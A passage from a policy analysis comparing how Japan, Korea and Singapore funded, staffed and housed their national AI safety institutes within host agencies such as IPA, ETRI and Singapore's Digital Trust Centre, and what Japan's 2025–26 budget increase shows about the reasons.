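| Digital Trust Centre (host) | From October 2022 | S$50 million | All the centre's work | Digital Trust Centre |
| Korea's institute | October 2024 | About 30 people | Plan: 10 ETRI staff and about 20 recruits | Asia Economy |
| ETRI (host) | November 2024 | 8 people | Staff it lent to the institute at the opening | Asia Economy |
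| Korea's institute | September 2026 | 6 people | Technical staff only | Kim Dong-won |

Hiramoto counted about 20 full-time staff at Japan's AI Safety Institute and 10 who combined their work there with another job, which matches both official totals.

The size of the British institute, with which Japanese officials compare their own, is less certain. AISI Japan put it at about 200 people in March 2026. The Cabinet Office reported more than 200 as of September 2025, including 90 specialists, and a target of 300. But a New York Times article of May 2026, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the number of employees at roughly 100. The reporter may have counted only the specialists. The article put the institute's government funding at £360 million, and the government announced another £120 million in October, according to The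 Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Neither article gives the period that the money covers.

Singapore does not seem to have published a budget for its AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million grant, which could be mistaken for one, began almost 20 months before the centre was also named the institute. According to IMDA's *Trust Tech*, the grant belongs to a national research plan and pays for all the centre's work, not only AI safety. It averages S$10 million a year over five years, and the share that goes to safety is not public. The centre writes the amount with a bare dollar sign, which foreign readers could take to mean US dollars, but it is worth about US$39 million at 2026 exchange rates.

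Korea's government published staffing plans for its institute but apparently no budget. The $7.2 million it pledged in San Francisco was for four years of research on synthetic content, so it does not show the institute's running costs. The institute was to open with ten people from ETRI and some on loan from other bodies, but it opened with eight. It planned to grow to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. No later total seems to be public. If the institute did reach 30, the six technical staff the journalist Kim Dong-won counted in September 2026 would be a fifth of the workforce.

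Japan and Korea thus planned institutes of about the same size, although Japan's is an office that serves many ministries and Korea's has its own name and director. We can infer little about how much each government meant to spend from the legal form it chose.

### A lack of money or a low priority

In January 2026, METI described the staff and budget of Japan's institute as weak. In April, the Cabinet Office gave this as the reason the institute had not tested models and had produced only guides for companies. Both were writing two years after the institute was founded, when they had to justify much higher spending. Their remarks explain how a small budget affected the institute, but they do not show that a lack of money led the government to choose IPA.

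Japan had money for AI in general. Its AI budget for fiscal 2025 was ¥196.9 billion, according to a Cabinet Office summary. The institute received ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget, equal to about 0.2 per cent of that amount. Asia Economy reported that Korea's science ministry presented its plan for the institute in October 2024 at a meeting mainly about cloud computing, and that the government had already secured 400 billion won to develop cloud software. Singapore's government was already paying for a series of testing programmes at IMDA when it designated the centre.

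All three governments could have afforded larger institutes. They may have spent little because they gave AI safety a low priority, or because they were being careful. Nobody knew in early 2024 whether safety institutes would last, and a small office in an existing agency is easy to enlarge or close. The size of the budgets alone doesn't show whether a government was cautious or short of money.

The shortage of specialists affects rich governments too. At a House hearing in July 2026, Kratsios said the experts the American centre needed could easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted to attract them for limited "tours of duty". Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year, five times the amount in his own bill.

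But this shortage is a poor reason to put an institute inside an existing agency. The agency's pay rules usually apply to the institute too, as has happened in Japan. The British institute also belongs to a ministry, yet it paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year, according to Asia Economy. Freedom over pay helps an institute hire, and a government can grant or refuse that freedom whether or not the institute is part of an existing agency.

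### Skills the hosts already had

The rival explanation is that each government chose its host because the people who knew most about the subject already worked there. On this view, the governments would have made the same choices even with plenty of money.

Singapore fits this explanation best, since the Digital Trust Centre was working on a related problem before anyone proposed a safety institute. But IMDA had more practical experience of testing, so the government would have chosen it on expertise alone. Choosing the centre makes sense if the government wanted the institute to focus on research and did not mind where the testing took place.

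IPA's strengths in information security, software and data suited the institute's early guides, several of which are about data quality and attacks on AI systems. Those strengths were much less suited to testing advanced models. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office said that Japan's knowledge of AI safety lay in its national research bodies, and IPA was only one of the five it named. A government looking mainly for AI expertise would probably have considered AIST or the National Institute of Informatics first.

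On paper, ETRI is well qualified to host the institute, since it develops models and its researchers have written international standards for testing AI. But the government's staffing plan makes expertise less convincing as the main reason for choosing it. About 20 of the 30 staff were to be new recruits, and the government looked outside ETRI for a director. The ETRI researcher who proposed the testing standard stayed in ETRI's standards division. If the science ministry had chosen ETRI for its staff's expertise, more of them would probably have moved into the institute.

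In each country, the host's expertise made it a reasonable choice, but that expertise does much less to explain why the government chose the host over another body that knew as much or more.

### Ministerial control and the wish to avoid a regulator

Two further explanations have little to do with either saving or skill.

A ministry may put an institute in an agency it already supervises because it wants to keep control. METI supervised IPA, and Korea's science ministry supervised ETRI, so each could fund and instruct the new institute through existing channels. In Singapore, IMDA was already one of the centre's two funders, and one of its officials now leads on the institute's policy. Governments would have had to decide which minister a free-standing body answered to, and rival ministries could have claimed a share of control.

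The Japanese ruling party's request for joint supervision by the Cabinet Office supports this explanation indirectly, because it suggests that the party thought METI had too much control. But a wish for control can explain only why the host belonged to METI, not why it was IPA rather than AIST, since METI supervises both. METI also did not keep sole control of IPA, because the Digital Agency became joint supervisor in April 2025.

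Governments may also have wanted to avoid creating a regulator. Lawmakers are more likely to ask what powers an institute should have if it is a new agency with its own statute than if it is an office in an IT agency or a laboratory. Companies also have less reason to fear such an office. Singapore's choice is fairly consistent with this explanation, since it named a university centre with no power to issue fines as its safety institute, although IMDA, a regulator, had the most testing experience.

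Japan is moving towards binding rules, but its institute would still supply only technical help. A reform of the AI Act that officials drafted in November 2026 would let the government issue orders backed by penalties, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. The Cabinet Office had described this division of labour in April, when it wanted the institute to help officials draft both voluntary guidance and binding law.

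Japan therefore seems to be deliberately keeping its testers separate from its regulators, even after accepting the need for regulation. But the British institute also lacks regulatory powers, and it has no host agency. A wish to avoid a regulator explains why the three institutes lack powers much better than it explains why they are housed in existing agencies.

### What Japan did with new money

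Limited resources and existing expertise are both reasons for a government to place an AI safety institute inside an existing agency, so the placement alone does not show which reason led to it. The two reasons have different implications for what should happen when the shortage of resources ends.

If a government placed its institute in a host agency to save money, new funding gives it a reason to make the institute more independent. It could give the institute its own budget line and control over hiring, and later perhaps its own legal personality. That reason gets stronger as the institute grows, because the saving on overheads matters less. If the government chose the host for its expertise, it has no such reason and would probably spend the new money on the host's own experts. If a ministry wanted control, the money would probably keep going through that ministry, whoever does the work.

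Japan is the only one of the three countries with a large, publicly known increase in funding. Its institute's supplementary budget rose about 23-fold in one year, from ¥380 million to ¥8.8 billion. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, that is almost six times the American centre's annual funding from Congress, though some of the ¥8.8 billion goes to other bodies.

In instructions to the government's AI headquarters on 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, on a par with Britain's. The ruling party had asked for 60 as a first step, and the basic plan for AI that the cabinet adopted four days after her instructions called for an immediate doubling of staff. The Cabinet Office reprinted her instructions in its April plan, but the plan's roadmap provides for only 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. It gives no date for reaching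 200, by which time Britain may have 300.

Few of the new staff were to come from IPA. The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute was hiring mainly researchers and engineers. It also asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each, starting between April and July 2026. They would make up more than 40 per cent of the 30 extra staff the institute needed to reach 60. Five of the 13 would work on guidelines and certification for fields such as healthcare and robotics, three on security, one on foreign partners and one on a survey of how people use AI. The other three would handle administration, including accounts, contracts, personnel and internal rules. A host agency is supposed to do this work for an institute, so the saving on overheads was evidently limited.

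Much of the money was also meant for organizations outside IPA, such as private contractors and AIST, which was to study the safety of robots that work beside people. The government did not treat IPA as already having the expertise.

Yet AISI Japan's ties to IPA did not weaken. In July 2026 it still described its secretariat as an office inside IPA. Its new funding had come through METI, and the Cabinet Office had not become a joint supervisor.

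The Japanese case counts against the simple version of both explanations. Scarcity does not explain why Japan kept the institute in its host agency after receiving new money, and existing expertise does not explain why it then looked elsewhere for skills. Ministerial control fits better, because the institute's money and legal position stayed under METI while other people did more of the work. But habit would produce the same pattern, since officials rarely reorganise an office during a rapid expansion.

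A supplementary budget is also a single payment, and a government cannot responsibly found a permanent body on it. The Cabinet Office's regular request for fiscal 2026 apparently contained only ¥680 million for a new programme in which the institute and its partners would work on the security of AI agents. The science and innovation chapter of its fiscal 2027 request does not name the institute. The nearest item is a new ¥100.9 billion programme, mostly to promote AI made for particular industries, which also covers safety and risk evaluation of high-performance AI, according to the Cabinet Office. METI could still request money for the institute separately. But until the institute has a secure regular income, defenders of the scarcity explanation can reasonably say that the shortage has not ended.

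It will be easier to tell whether lack of money explains the institute's place in IPA if its regular budget grows, or if the AI bill planned for 2027 gives lawmakers a chance to move it. If lawmakers give it a secure income and a statutory role but still leave it in IPA, that explanation will be hard to defend.

Korea is a weaker test of the same kind, with no known increase in funding. The Korean lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon reversed the argument, treating the host as a cause of the shortage.

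### The costs of sharing a host

Complaints like Lee's date back to the institute's first day, when Asia Economy contrasted its eight people from ETRI with the British institute's staff of about 130. The comparison is a little unfair, since the British institute was a year old and had grown out of an existing taskforce. A free-standing Korean institute might also have opened with a handful of people. Stronger evidence for the complaint is that two years later the institute still recruited through ETRI and had fewer than ten people testing models. Working under an AI developer also creates a conflict of interest, which more money would not remove.

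In May 2026 an executive of IPA, which hosts Japan's AI Safety Institute, gave a presentation on the agency's management reforms. It listed the tasks IPA had taken on since 2024, beginning with the institute's secretariat in February of that year. In 2025 IPA added work on cybersecurity for national defence and security, a labelling scheme for secure devices, and responsibility for investments and loan guarantees in fields such as semiconductors and AI. The executive warned that an agency that grows this way splits into silos unless it deliberately connects its parts. When that happens, departments pursue their own goals and make separate arrangements with outside partners, priorities become unclear, and people, budgets and information end up scattered.

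The warning was about IPA as a whole, and the presentation gave no example of the institute failing to work with another department. But the institute is more exposed to the problem than most of IPA's units, because its policy comes from outside the agency and many of its staff are on loan. Those on loan have little reason to learn what IPA's other centres are doing, although the agency's security specialists are one of the main advantages of having the institute there.

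IPA began its reforms in July 2025. It appointed executive officers for fields that cut across departments, including AI and security, and set up a central planning office for strategy, personnel and finance. It also has a chief AI officer, whose duties include AI safety. This arrangement could help the institute draw on the rest of the agency, but it also gives IPA's managers a say in AI safety, for which the government had already created a director, a steering committee and a council.

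The reforms also change how the institute competes for resources, because IPA's board now reviews which fields should receive more people and money and which projects it should reconsider. The supplementary budget protects the institute for now, since the government has tied that money to particular work. Once the money runs out, the institute's managers may have to compete for staff with colleagues who guarantee loans to chipmakers.
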